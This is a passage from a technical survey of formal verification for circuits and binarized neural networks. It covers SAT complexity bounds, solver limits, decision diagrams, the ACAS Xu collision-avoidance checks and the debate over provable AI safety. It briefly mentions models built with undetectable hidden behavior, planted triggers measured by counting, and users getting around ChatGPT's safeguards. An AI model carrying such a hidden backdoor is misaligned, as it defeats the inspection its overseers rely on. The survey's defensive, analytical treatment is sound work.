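| OpenAI, main text | $2^{10^{10}}$ variables | – |
| OpenAI, Appendix D | $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses | – |
| Anthropic, one clause per variable | $2^{33858}$ clauses | about $2^{420}$ clauses |
| Anthropic, any 3-SAT formula | $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables | $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$ variables (estimate) |

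The OpenAI figures show only where exhaustive search ends. Majdoddin estimates that the Appendix D version starts to beat the best known algorithms at about $2^{4.4 \times 10^{10}}$ clauses.

Lowering the threshold from $2^{33858}$ to $2^{420}$ still leaves it far above the number of atoms in the observable universe, about $2^{266}$. Formulas with one clause per variable are also unusually sparse. The Tseitin encoding gives three or four clauses per gate, and at 4.26 clauses per variable Majdoddin's threshold is $2^{10766}$. By comparison, two copies of Kresse and colleagues' largest network need only about $2^{13}$ clauses for their gates.

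Better constants will not close this gap. Majdoddin proved that, counting only the main term of the running time, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's recursion and its known variants can gain on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables. OpenAI's algorithm is outside this class, but Majdoddin expects its threshold to stay near $2^{370000}$ variables even with plausible improvements.

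Circuits pose another obstacle, which would remain even with ideal constants. The bound depends on the number of variables in the formula, and the Tseitin encoding adds one for every gate. A circuit with 784 input bits and 48,000 gates, like the smaller digit classifiers described earlier, produces a formula with 48,784 variables. Dividing that by $\sqrt{\log_2 48784}$, which is about 3.9, gives an exponent of roughly 12,400, while trying every input takes $2^{784}$ runs.

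*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extends the speedup to every problem whose certificates a Turing machine can check in *t* steps. The search takes $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps. For circuits this has the same drawback, because the time to check a counterexample grows with the number of gates.

### What replaces the old lower bounds

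Most lower bounds that relied on ETH survive in a weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves SAT for CNF formulas of length *L* in time $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The new algorithms don't contradict this, since $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*.

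Brunner and colleagues proved that this lower bound carries over to any new problem that 3-SAT can be translated into while keeping the size roughly proportional. Goyal and Dutta's gadget translation does this for binarized networks. So if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true, no method checks every binarized network of size *L* in time $2^{L^{0.99}}$. For practical purposes this is about as discouraging as the old bound, but it still depends on a conjecture, and what happened to ETH is a reason to be less confident in it.

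Brunner and colleagues list as open a further hypothesis in which the exponent depends only on the number of variables, *n*. It states that no algorithm solves CNF formulas with clauses of any length in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ times a polynomial in the number of clauses, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. Since these formulas are circuits with *n* input bits, the hypothesis, if true, implies that no method for checking arbitrary circuits can be much faster in the worst case than trying every input.

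### P and NP

ETH would have implied that P and NP differ, but its refutation leaves open whether they are equal, because the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the refutation lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent. His confidence rose to 96 percent in November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. The proofs show that circuits of addition and multiplication gates can't compute the permanent of a matrix with polynomially many gates. They do not settle the question for Boolean circuits. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, report talk of unpublished results, but no proof about P and NP is public.

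Settling whether P equals NP might change little for someone checking circuits. If they are equal, the polynomial bounding a SAT algorithm's running time could be so large that the algorithm is as useless in practice as the new ones for 3-SAT. If they differ, some circuits are hard to check, but a given trained circuit may still be easy.

Someone could also create the worst case deliberately, since under standard cryptographic assumptions they can build a model with hidden behavior that no efficient inspection can find.

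## Which circuits are hard to check in practice, and what helps

The worst-case theorems don't predict whether checking a particular trained circuit will take a second or a century. Circuit size isn't a reliable predictor either, since SAT-based tools have proved properties of designs with tens of millions of gates and failed on others with about a thousand.

### Fifty million gates in forty minutes

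In *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping*, Liu and Young compared a 64-bit multiplier with a version rewritten by an optimization program. They made 1,024 copies of each and joined them in a miter with 52.6 million gates. ABC, a widely used open-source tool, took 2,371 seconds on one processor thread to prove that the two sides agree. Because the copies are independent, this amounts to solving 1,024 problems of about 51,000 gates in 2.3 seconds each. They did the same with a circuit that calculates the logarithm of a 32-bit input. That miter was only 18 percent larger, but ABC had not finished it after 122 days.

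ABC's method is SAT sweeping. It runs both circuits on random inputs and notes which internal signals always have the same value. Then it works from the inputs toward the outputs, asks a solver to prove each suspected pair equal, and merges the pair if the proof succeeds. Suppose someone builds the alarm differently:

- h1 = a AND b
- h2 = a AND c
- h3 = b AND c
- h4 = h2 OR h3
- y′ = h1 OR h4

Signal h1 equals g1 in the original alarm, and h4 equals g3, which is (a OR b) AND c. Once ABC merges these pairs, both outputs are an OR of the same two signals, so nothing remains to prove. Optimization programs change a circuit a little at a time, so many internal signals remain in the new version, which makes the rewritten multiplier easy to compare with the original.

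With clause learning alone, a solver can fail to match even identical circuits. *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the solver Kissat on 324 circuits, each paired with an identical copy of itself. Kissat solved all of them within 5,000 seconds each, but only 296 when both sweeping and a related technique for recognizing identical gates were switched off. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) describes a version of sweeping that uses hundreds of processor cores.

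### Multipliers that defeat solvers at 16 bits

Two multipliers that add their partial products in different orders share few internal signals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) that modern SAT solvers cannot prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers agree. A 16-bit multiplier has about 1,400 gates by the count used earlier for 8-bit multipliers, so the whole miter has fewer than 3,000.

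Chen and colleagues also timed a SAT solver on pairs of internal signals in one industrial circuit comparison. The table lists its times beside those of exact simulation, which in effect compares the two signals' complete truth tables.

| Input bits | Gates | SAT solver | Exact simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 353 | 1.75 s | under 0.01 s |
| 22 | 556 | 29 s | 0.02 s |
| 26 | 807 | 904 s | 0.65 s |
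| 30 | 1,097 | over 1 hour | 13 s |
| 32 | 2,262 | over 1 hour | 132 s |
| 64 | 2,046 | under 0.01 s | over 1 hour |
| 96 | 4,280 | under 0.01 s | over 1 hour |

On the pair with 26 inputs, the solver took more than a thousand times as long as testing all 67 million input combinations. Yet it settled the pair with the most gates almost instantly.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the many long chains of XOR gates in adders. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so a single guess by the solver can determine the outputs of many other gates. An XOR gate's output always depends on both inputs, so in a chain that combines 20 bits, the result is still undetermined after the solver has assigned 19 of them.

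Progress on multipliers has been slow. Beame and Liew's *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) cites Armin Biere's 2016 assessment that no known technique starting from clauses could prove xy = yx beyond 16 bits, or x(y + z) = xy + xz at 12 bits. In *Split-BDD Multiplier Verification Benchmarks* (Biere, Konrad and colleagues, 2025), Kissat and the roughly twenty-year-old solver MiniSat were given 27 multiplier problems of 16 to 48 bits, with an hour for each problem. They solved the same ten, and MiniSat was slightly faster. On a family of comparisons that mostly involve 16-bit multipliers, neither the specialist solvers of Green and colleagues nor the best competition winner solved any of the four test formulas.

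Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, gives a partial explanation. For standard designs of *n*-bit multipliers, every resolution proof that (xy)z = x(yz) has at least

$$2^{c\,(n/\log n)^{1/4}}$$

steps for some constant *c* > 0. The main ideas of the proof came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound applies to every clause-learning solver as *n* grows, but it explains little about the sizes that matter in practice. With *c* = 1, it would guarantee only about four steps at 64 bits. For xy = yx, resolution proofs of polynomial size do exist, and solvers fail to find them.

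### A hash function with 125,000 gates

A cryptographic hash function turns a message into a short string of bits and is designed so that nobody can work back from the string to a message. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, processes 512 bits at a time in 64 rounds, with about 600 additions of 32-bit numbers. At five gates per full adder, the additions need about 96,000 gates, and the remaining logic brings the total to roughly 125,000. The most accurate MNIST circuit described earlier has ten times as many gates.

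One could try to invert the function by asking a solver to prove that the output is never a given string. If the string came from a real message, that claim is false, and the counterexample is at most 512 bits long. Even so, nobody has publicly inverted the full function, with a SAT solver or otherwise, and trying messages one by one would take about $2^{256}$ attempts.

How hard a circuit is to check also depends on the property being checked. For example, a sweeping tool would quickly prove that the same 125,000-gate circuit is equivalent to an identical copy of itself, by merging matching gates one pair at a time.

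### What makes learned circuits hard

Classifiers contain a lot of counting. If a binarized neuron has 500 inputs and a threshold of 250, at least 250 of those inputs must have values before its output is certain, so a solver has to guess many values before it reaches a conflict.

*In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also points out that a solver can often deduce nothing about a neuron's inputs until the neuron's output is fixed. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, and its first input is 0. If the output is already fixed at 1, the other two inputs must be 1, but if the output is still open, neither input can be deduced. Most neurons have no fixed output for much of the search, because the property being checked fixes values only at the network's inputs and outputs.

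Counters also make the formula large. The encoding that Narodytska and colleagues use adds variables roughly in proportion to the number of inputs times the threshold. The neuron with 500 inputs needs on the order of 125,000 extra variables, and a layer of 300 such neurons would need almost 40 million. Logic gate networks count only in the output layer, which slowed Kresse and colleagues' checks more than any other layer.

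Cheng and colleagues made the formula smaller by sharing counters between neurons, but training does not arrange the weights in any pattern, so the overlaps are irregular. They proved that finding the best way to share is NP-hard. They used an approximate method, and one of their two proofs took 41 minutes with it and 31 without it.

A pairwise check doubles the circuit without offering the shortcut that works for hardware. Because the two copies receive different inputs, corresponding gates need not agree. How many still do depends on the property. Take a three-layer logic gate network with 100 input bits, in which each output bit depends on eight of them at random:

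- If the two inputs differ only in two bits for gender, about 85 percent of the output bits can't see the difference and are the same in both copies.
- If 60 of the bits encode numbers and every number may shift, fewer than one output bit in a thousand is certain to stay the same.

Checks also seem to be hard when the threshold is near the true boundary between the property holding and failing, as in the slowest checks by Kresse and colleagues. If a property fails by a wide margin, there are many counterexamples, and if it holds by a wide margin, a crude argument may prove it. The evidence is mixed, though. Narodytska and colleagues ran the same robustness checks with a SAT solver and a solver for linear inequalities over whole numbers. On two of the three datasets, the second solver was slowest at medium tolerances, as this explanation predicts, but the SAT solver showed no such peak.

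### Training a network for the solver

A developer who controls training can avoid some of these difficulties. Narodytska and colleagues trained binarized networks with four hidden layers and 623,000 weights on three sets of small grayscale images. Their main change was to allow weights of 0 as well as +1 and −1. A stored real-valued weight close to zero becomes 0, which removes that input and leaves the neuron with fewer bits to count.

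Between 5 and 7 percent of the weights remained. Accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4% on ordinary MNIST, but rose from 82.1% to 84.1% on clothing images and from 74.3% to 78.2% on digits with photographic backgrounds.

Most checks of the unmodified networks ran out of time or exceeded 10 gigabytes of memory while the program was still writing the formula. For the sparse networks, the solver finished at least 95 percent of the checks within 100 seconds in all but one of the settings tested.

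They also tried to keep neurons' outputs constant over a range of inputs. During training, they calculated a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's sum over that range and favored weights that gave both bounds the same sign. When the signs match, the neuron's output is constant over the range, and the formula can leave out its counter. This made about 40 percent of the neurons constant on average and made solving three to six times faster.

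But a network that is easier to check can also be less robust. In one MNIST comparison with a tolerance of five brightness levels, the number of images with a harmful change rose from 13 to 43 out of 100 after the researchers added this reward. Studies should therefore report solving time and the number of counterexamples separately. The method also doesn't help with a network that someone else has already trained, and the researchers tested it only on images of 28 by 28 pixels.

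### Tabulating and checking small parts

The truth table networks of Benamira and colleagues go further by replacing each block with its truth table, so the solver never has to process the arithmetic inside. But this works only for small blocks, and the layer that adds up the scores still has many inputs.

Tabulation can also complete checks of existing circuits when other methods fail. The logarithm circuit that ABC could not finish checking has only 32 input bits, or 4.3 billion combinations. Liu and Young's program tried them all on a graphics processor and proved the whole miter in 1.4 days. Chen and colleagues' tool picks a method for each pair of signals, using simulation where XOR chains are dense and a SAT solver elsewhere. It proved 23 more of 50 industrial comparisons than ABC did.

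To compare two signals that depend on too many inputs, Liu and Young's program checks one small part of the circuit at a time. It treats a few internal signals as free inputs and compares the two signals' truth tables over those inputs. If the tables match, the two signals are equal. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, because the tables may differ only on combinations of values that never occur.

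This can happen with the alarm's gates, where g1 is *a* AND *b* and g2 is *a* OR *b*. The signals "g2 AND NOT g1" and "g2 XOR g1" are equal, since both are 1 when exactly one of *a* and *b* is on. But if g1 and g2 are treated as free inputs, the signals differ when g1 = 1 and g2 = 0. That combination is impossible because *a* OR *b* is on whenever *a* AND *b* is. To prove the signals equal, the program would have to extend the part back to *a* and *b*.

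A chip designer can often name useful places to cut, such as the carry between two halves of an adder. In a learned circuit, nobody chose the intermediate signals for their meaning, so a program has to search for the cuts. The search can also start from a good reference design. *ReVEAL* (2025) uses a neural network to infer how an optimized multiplier is built, then selects a verified multiplier with the same structure and has a SAT solver compare the two. A wrong guess may waste time, but it can't produce a false proof.

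### Algebra for the arithmetic

Algebra works better than clauses on most multipliers. It treats each bit as a number that is 0 or 1 and each gate as an equation. A half adder takes two bits *p* and *q* and outputs a sum bit *s* = *p* + *q* − 2*pq* and a carry *c* = *pq*. Therefore

$$s + 2c = p + q,$$

and the awkward product *pq* has disappeared.

Take a multiplier for the two-bit numbers $2a_1 + a_0$ and $2b_1 + b_0$. Its lowest output bit is $s_0 = a_0b_0$. One half adder adds $a_1b_0$ and $a_0b_1$, giving $s_1$ and a carry $c$. Another adds $a_1b_1$ and $c$, giving $s_2$ and $s_3$. Working back from the outputs,

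$$\begin{aligned}
s_0 + 2s_1 + 4s_2 + 8s_3 &= s_0 + 2s_1 + 4(a_1b_1 + c) \\
&= a_0b_0 + 2(a_1b_0 + a_0b_1) + 4a_1b_1 \\
&= (2a_1 + a_0)(2b_1 + b_0).
\end{aligned}$$

This proves the circuit correct for all 16 inputs without trying any of them. The same cancellation works at 64 bits for some designs.

It fails for designs whose last stage is a fast adder, which calculates carries in parallel from products of many signals. The intermediate polynomials then become enormous. Kaufmann and Saccomani certified the results of two tools that use SAT to get past this obstacle:

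- AMulet2 replaces the fast adder with a simple one that passes carries along bit by bit. A SAT solver proves that the two adders agree, and algebra proves the simplified multiplier correct. It made this replacement in 144 of the 192 designs.
- TalisMan2 guesses linear equations between signals, such as *s* + 2*c* = *x* + *y* + *z* for a full adder, and has a SAT solver prove each one. A complete proof used between 62 and 16,997 of these equations.

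In both cases, the solver handles only small questions about parts of the circuit. Lean then checks the combined argument, which takes 16 to 34 seconds for most of AMulet2's designs. The slowest design, which uses an unusual arrangement of counters to add the partial products, takes 396 seconds, mostly for the algebra.

Algebraic verification needs an equation to prove, such as the one that defines a multiplier, and an image classifier as a whole has no such equation. A popcount has one because its output, read as a number, equals the sum of its input bits, so algebra could plausibly verify the counters inside a classifier. But choosing the winning class means comparing counts, which involves an inequality. Even getting from an equation between numbers to their individual bits can require exponentially many terms in the standard algebraic proof system, according to a proof Liew cites.

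### Compiling a circuit into a decision diagram

A developer with many questions about one circuit may prefer to convert it once into a form that makes each question quick to answer, such as a binary decision diagram. Each node in the diagram tests one input bit and has two arrows, one for 0 and one for 1, each leading to another node or to the final output. Every path tests the bits in the same order, and the program that builds the diagram merges nodes that behave identically.

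The size can depend heavily on the order. Take ($x_1$ AND $y_1$) OR ($x_2$ AND $y_2$), a small case of the earlier example of a formula whose CNF explodes. If each *x* comes just before its partner, four nodes are enough:

| Node | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y_1$ |
| $y_1$ | $x_2$ | output 1 |
| $x_2$ | output 0 | $y_2$ |
| $y_2$ | output 0 | output 1 |

If both *x* bits come first, the diagram needs six:

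| Node | If 0, go to | If 1, go to |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $x_2$ (A) | $x_2$ (B) |
| $x_2$ (A) | output 0 | $y_2$ |
| $x_2$ (B) | $y_1$ (A) | $y_1$ (B) |
| $y_1$ (A) | output 0 | output 1 |
| $y_1$ (B) | $y_2$ | output 1 |
| $y_2$ | output 0 | output 1 |

With the second order, the diagram has to track which *x* bits were on until it reaches the *y* bits. With 30 pairs, the first order needs 60 nodes and the second about 2.1 billion. A pairwise robustness check should likewise place each bit next to its counterpart in the other input. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general.

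Once the diagram exists, many questions are easy to answer. For a fixed order, each function has exactly one fully merged diagram, so we can check whether two circuits are equivalent by comparing their diagrams. Counting the inputs that give output 1 takes one pass from the bottom up. At each node, the fraction of inputs that give output 1 is the average of the fractions at the two nodes its arrows lead to. In the four-node diagram, these fractions are 1/2 for $y_2$, 1/4 for $x_2$, 5/8 for $y_1$ and 7/16 for $x_1$, so seven of the 16 inputs give output 1.

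A single binarized neuron always has a diagram of manageable size, because the diagram only has to track the number of matches so far. With *n* inputs it needs at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 nodes, or about 308,000 for a 784-pixel image. A network's diagram can be much larger, because it may have to track several neurons' counts at once. After 100 inputs, one neuron can have 101 different counts, but the number of combinations for ten neurons could approach $101^{10}$, or about $10^{20}$.

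In 2019, Andy Shih, Arthur Choi, Adnan Darwiche and others compiled binarized networks into diagrams of this general kind. Narodytska and colleagues report that the diagrams were often compact because compilation removes redundancy in the network, with large reductions in size on some benchmarks. The diagrams supported exact counts and logical explanations of individual predictions.

Ordinary decision diagrams grow too large for multiplication, whatever the variable order. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, attribute the hardware industry's move toward SAT solvers to the diagrams' trouble with complex arithmetic. A split diagram, which uses fresh copies of the input variables for each output bit, can represent the multiplication function in polynomial size, but building one from a given circuit can still fail. With a memory limit of 60 gigabytes, Biere and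 colleagues could build them for only 128 of 252 multipliers. Many of those 128 led to identical formulas, leaving 27 distinct problems to run on Kissat and MiniSat.

### Counting the counterexamples

Exact counting needs either a diagram or a solver that tracks every region of satisfying assignments, and both can become infeasible. Approximate counters instead use the random XOR conditions described earlier for Yang and colleagues' checks. Teodora Baluta and colleagues introduced this approach for binarized networks in 2019 and used it to estimate how often small changes alter a prediction, how well a hidden trigger planted in a network works, and how often a prediction depends on a sensitive attribute.

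According to Narodytska and colleagues, these counts took up to 24 hours for a network with about 50,000 parameters, and many did not finish. Counting was much easier on their own sparse networks, where an approximate counter given ten minutes per image finished about 80 percent of the images known to have a harmful change. On MNIST, a stronger penalty on large weights cut the average formula from 224,000 clauses to 20,000 and raised the share of finished counts from 71 to 100 percent.

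For these images, an average of 4 to 7 percent of the allowed changes were harmful on ordinary digits and clothing, and about 17 percent on digits with photographic backgrounds. If 4 percent of changes are harmful, 100 random changes have a 98 percent chance of including at least one harmful change, so random testing would often have been enough to show that these images were not robust. But the share may be tiny for some images despite these averages, and for those a solver has a much greater advantage over testing.

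The averages also leave out images with no harmful change and images whose count did not finish. They apply to the black-and-white patterns the network derives from images, and several grayscale images can produce the same pattern. The averages therefore do not give the probability that a random change to a random photograph alters the prediction.

### What a timeout means

A solver that times out has neither found a counterexample nor proved that none exists. Later checks have shown that the property can be either true or false in such cases. With a plain encoding, Cheng and colleagues' solver ran for 90 minutes without determining whether any image could score at least 60% for two digits at once. With shared counters, it found such an image in under 11 minutes. ABC ran for 122 days on the logarithm circuits without reaching a verdict, and the property there turned out to be true.

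A long unfinished search also doesn't make the property measurably more likely to hold. Eight hours of clause learning don't give the statistical bound on the failure rate that a million random tests without a failure would, because the solver does not sample inputs at random and usually can't report what share of them it has ruled out. The 19 German Credit circuits that Kresse and colleagues' solver did not finish checking may be fair at low confidence thresholds or grossly unfair.

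Reports of verified accuracy should count images that timed out as unproved. Excluding them would inflate the figure, because the remaining images are the ones that were easy to settle.

When a full check is too slow, a developer can still get partial results by splitting the inputs into cases, for example by an applicant's housing status, and running the solver on each. A proof for homeowners holds for every homeowner, even if the solver never finishes the case for tenants. Likewise, if the solver proves a circuit fair for confidence above 0.8 but times out with the threshold at 0.7, the first proof still holds.

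## Which safety properties can be written as formulas

However fast it runs, a solver can prove only properties that someone has written as formulas. Some of the properties people want from a classifier can be fully expressed this way. For others, the available formula expresses only a weaker property, and a few of the most important have no agreed formula.

| Property | Is there a formula? | What the formula leaves open |
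|---|---|---|
| The output stays within limits for a named range of inputs | Yes | Inputs outside the range |
| A higher income never turns an approval into a refusal | Yes | Whether the approvals are sensible |
| Two people who differ only in gender get the same decision | Yes | Unequal treatment through related features, such as occupation |
| Small changes to a given image do not change its class | Yes, as a stand-in for correctness | Whether the class is right, and all other images |
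| A car's camera system never misses a pedestrian | Not over pixels | – |
| A chatbot never helps anyone do harm | Not over text | – |

### Properties with a complete formula

The income rule is an example of monotonicity, the property that raising an input never lowers the output. The alarm should have it too, since switching a sensor on should never switch the alarm off. To check this, an engineer writes the alarm twice, as for global robustness, and adds five clauses. Three, (¬a ∨ a′), (¬b ∨ b′) and (¬c ∨ c′), ensure that every sensor that is on in the first copy is also on in the second. The other two, (y) and (¬y′), require the first alarm to be on and the second to be off. For the correct alarm, the resulting 29 clauses are unsatisfiable. The faulty alarm has a counterexample, because it is on at 110 and off at 111. The engineer can find this fault without first deciding how many sensors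 should set off the alarm.

Fairness between matched people, as Kresse and colleagues define it, is just as easy to state, but it is narrower than what most people mean by fairness. A developer can satisfy it by removing gender from the inputs, because the two people's records are then identical. The classifier could still refuse women more often than men by relying on occupation or working hours.

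Such properties can be awkward to write for a verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortcomings of VNN-LIB, the standard format for neural network properties. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for one small image, and the engineer has to negate the property by hand. Properties that compare two inputs, such as fairness, could not be expressed without special tools. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, removes this limit.

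### Avoiding another aircraft

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. It uses seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), both speeds and the angles between them. It gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong left or right turn, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The original rules fill a table of about two gigabytes. Engineers replaced it with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes.

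Because the inputs are few and have a physical meaning, engineers can write rules about them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten. In words, the third rule is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving toward the aircraft, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, the precondition is:

| Quantity | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
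| Direction to the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to one's own | At least 3.10 radians (177.6°), where π (180°) is head-on |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

The networks give the best advisory the lowest score, so the property's conclusion is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks they tested.

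The formula is precise, but it covers fewer cases than the sentence does. Headings run from −π to π, so the formula covers an intruder one degree off a head-on course on one side, with a heading of 3.12, but not its mirror image at −3.12. In the cases it covers, the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more and are less than a second from meeting. In that time, even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, and a near mid-air collision means passing within 500 feet. The networks provably advise a turn in these encounters, but far too late to prevent a near mid-air collision.

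A counterexample sometimes reveals a mistake in the rule rather than in the network. Under the second rule, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 broke this rule. The behavior turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. Most of the 47 ACAS Xu cases that the winning verifier refuted in the 2026 competition are probably violations of this rule.

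As with the cruise controllers, a collision depends on a series of decisions, so Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks together with equations of flight. They assumed conditions that favored the system: perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backward from the possible near-collisions, second by second, to see whether any could result from an encounter that began out of range.

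The program usually took no more than a minute to find encounters that led to a near-collision. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation was much less effective. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million simulations contained no near-collision.

Bak and Tran did get a proof for a narrower range of conditions. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the networks receive rounded inputs, no near-collision occurs at any of the one-second steps. The proof took 32 minutes. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a near-collision.

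Sometimes a table can serve as the entire specification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with simplified open-source versions of the system. They ran a network on every entry of the table and stored the entries it got wrong. In use, the stored entries override the network, so the combination agrees with the table at every grid point. The best networks got at least 97 percent of the entries right, and for horizontal turns the combination was almost a thousand times smaller than the table.

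This is about as complete as a specification gets, but the horizontal version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and the check does not cover points between grid points. It also does not establish whether following the table prevents collisions.

### Recognizing a pedestrian

The corresponding rule for a car's camera would be

$$\text{for every image } x:\quad \mathrm{pedestrian}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{“pedestrian”},$$

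where *f* is the classifier. The right-hand side is easy to write. The left-hand side requires a formula that is true of exactly those pixel patterns that show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. Developers train a classifier because they have examples of pedestrians but no definition. If they had a definition, they could run it in place of the classifier.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same difficulty more generally. A specification should cover the inputs that the network will receive in use, but this set of inputs usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a small region around each image in a dataset. They call robustness in such a region a geometric property because it depends on distances between images, not on what the images show.

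These regions leave out most pictures of pedestrians. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and every pixel may change by up to 0.1. If a pedestrian in a black coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, the pixels along the edge of the coat change by 1, which puts the new picture outside the region. Raising the tolerance doesn't help. At 0.5, every region contains the same uniformly gray image, and the classifier can give that image only one class, so it can't be robust around both a picture with a pedestrian and a picture without one.

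An engineer can write a separate formula for shifting a picture sideways or darkening it, because these are known operations on pixels. But no list of such operations covers every variation in a pedestrian's posture, clothing and surroundings. A classifier can also be robust at a picture it classifies wrongly. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a lamppost, a proof of robustness at that picture guarantees the same mistake on every nearby picture.

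Safety properties for text are even harder to write as formulas. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes how researchers built the benchmark of text filters mentioned earlier. One of its two datasets concerns chatbots that should disclose that they are machines, and the other concerns harmful medical advice. A separate program converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and each property covers a box of such lists. A box can contain many lists that correspond to no sentence, and a rewording of a dangerous request may fall outside it.

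Even a perfect account of what sentences mean would not be enough to rule out helping with harm. A pharmacist and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words, and any formula over the input bits must treat those identical requests alike. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that harm and causation are hard to define in general, but points to theoretical proposals and to definitions for particular settings. One could also write the formula over features inside a language model, but its guarantee would then depend on whether the features are labeled accurately.

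### How a true proof can mislead

A verdict of UNSAT can be correct, with a fully checked proof, and still give people a false belief about the deployed system.

The precondition may exclude every input. If an engineer enters the heading in the collision rule as 177 degrees but the network expects radians, no input meets the precondition, because no heading exceeds π. The proof then covers no inputs, like the proofs for confidence thresholds that no input reached. Checking that at least one input meets the precondition would catch this mistake, but it would not catch a precondition that is too narrow, such as the one that omits mirror-image encounters.

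The code that turns measurements into bits may give the same bits to cases that should be treated differently. If it reduces every pixel to black or white, a pedestrian in a dark coat on a dark road can produce the same bits as the empty road, and no check of the circuit alone can reveal the missing pedestrian. To avoid this, an engineer has to include the original measurements in the analysis. In Bak and Tran's proof, the networks receive rounded positions, but the analysis covers every real position that rounds to them.

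The verified model may not be the one in use. A developer might distill a large network into a small circuit, verify the circuit and deploy the network. The ACAS Xu networks are compressed copies of a table, and Katz and colleagues found an input on which one network was inconsistent with the table, so a proof about the table would not have covered that network. A change of file format can also matter. Most verifiers read networks in the ONNX format, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition.

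Finally, the surrounding system or the world may differ from the proof's assumptions. Bak and Tran's proof would not apply if the intruder turned or a sensor gave a wrong reading. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover. Engineers formally verified its onboard software, but not its hardware or the physical process of landing. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

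### The debate over guarantees for AI

Some researchers want formal guarantees for advanced AI in general, and much of the debate is about how far these problems can be overcome. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. They expect AI to do much of the work. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes extracting readable code from a trained network and proving that the code adds any numbers correctly. Addition is an easy case because a formula can specify it completely. Tegmark also argues that AGI without at least a quantitative safety bound should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without one.

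*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* begins its case with the limits of testing. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade as engineers understood the theory better.

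The proposed solution has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If no single definition of harm is good enough, developers can use several at once. They can also aim for an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

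Dickson's main objection is that such a proof applies only to the world model, not to the world itself. Dickson argues that nobody can build an accurate enough model for the threats that worry people most. Predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. The starting data would be missing too, since mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes. A laboratory that receives a proof about a DNA synthesizer also can't easily confirm that its own machine matches the one in the proof.

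Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why.

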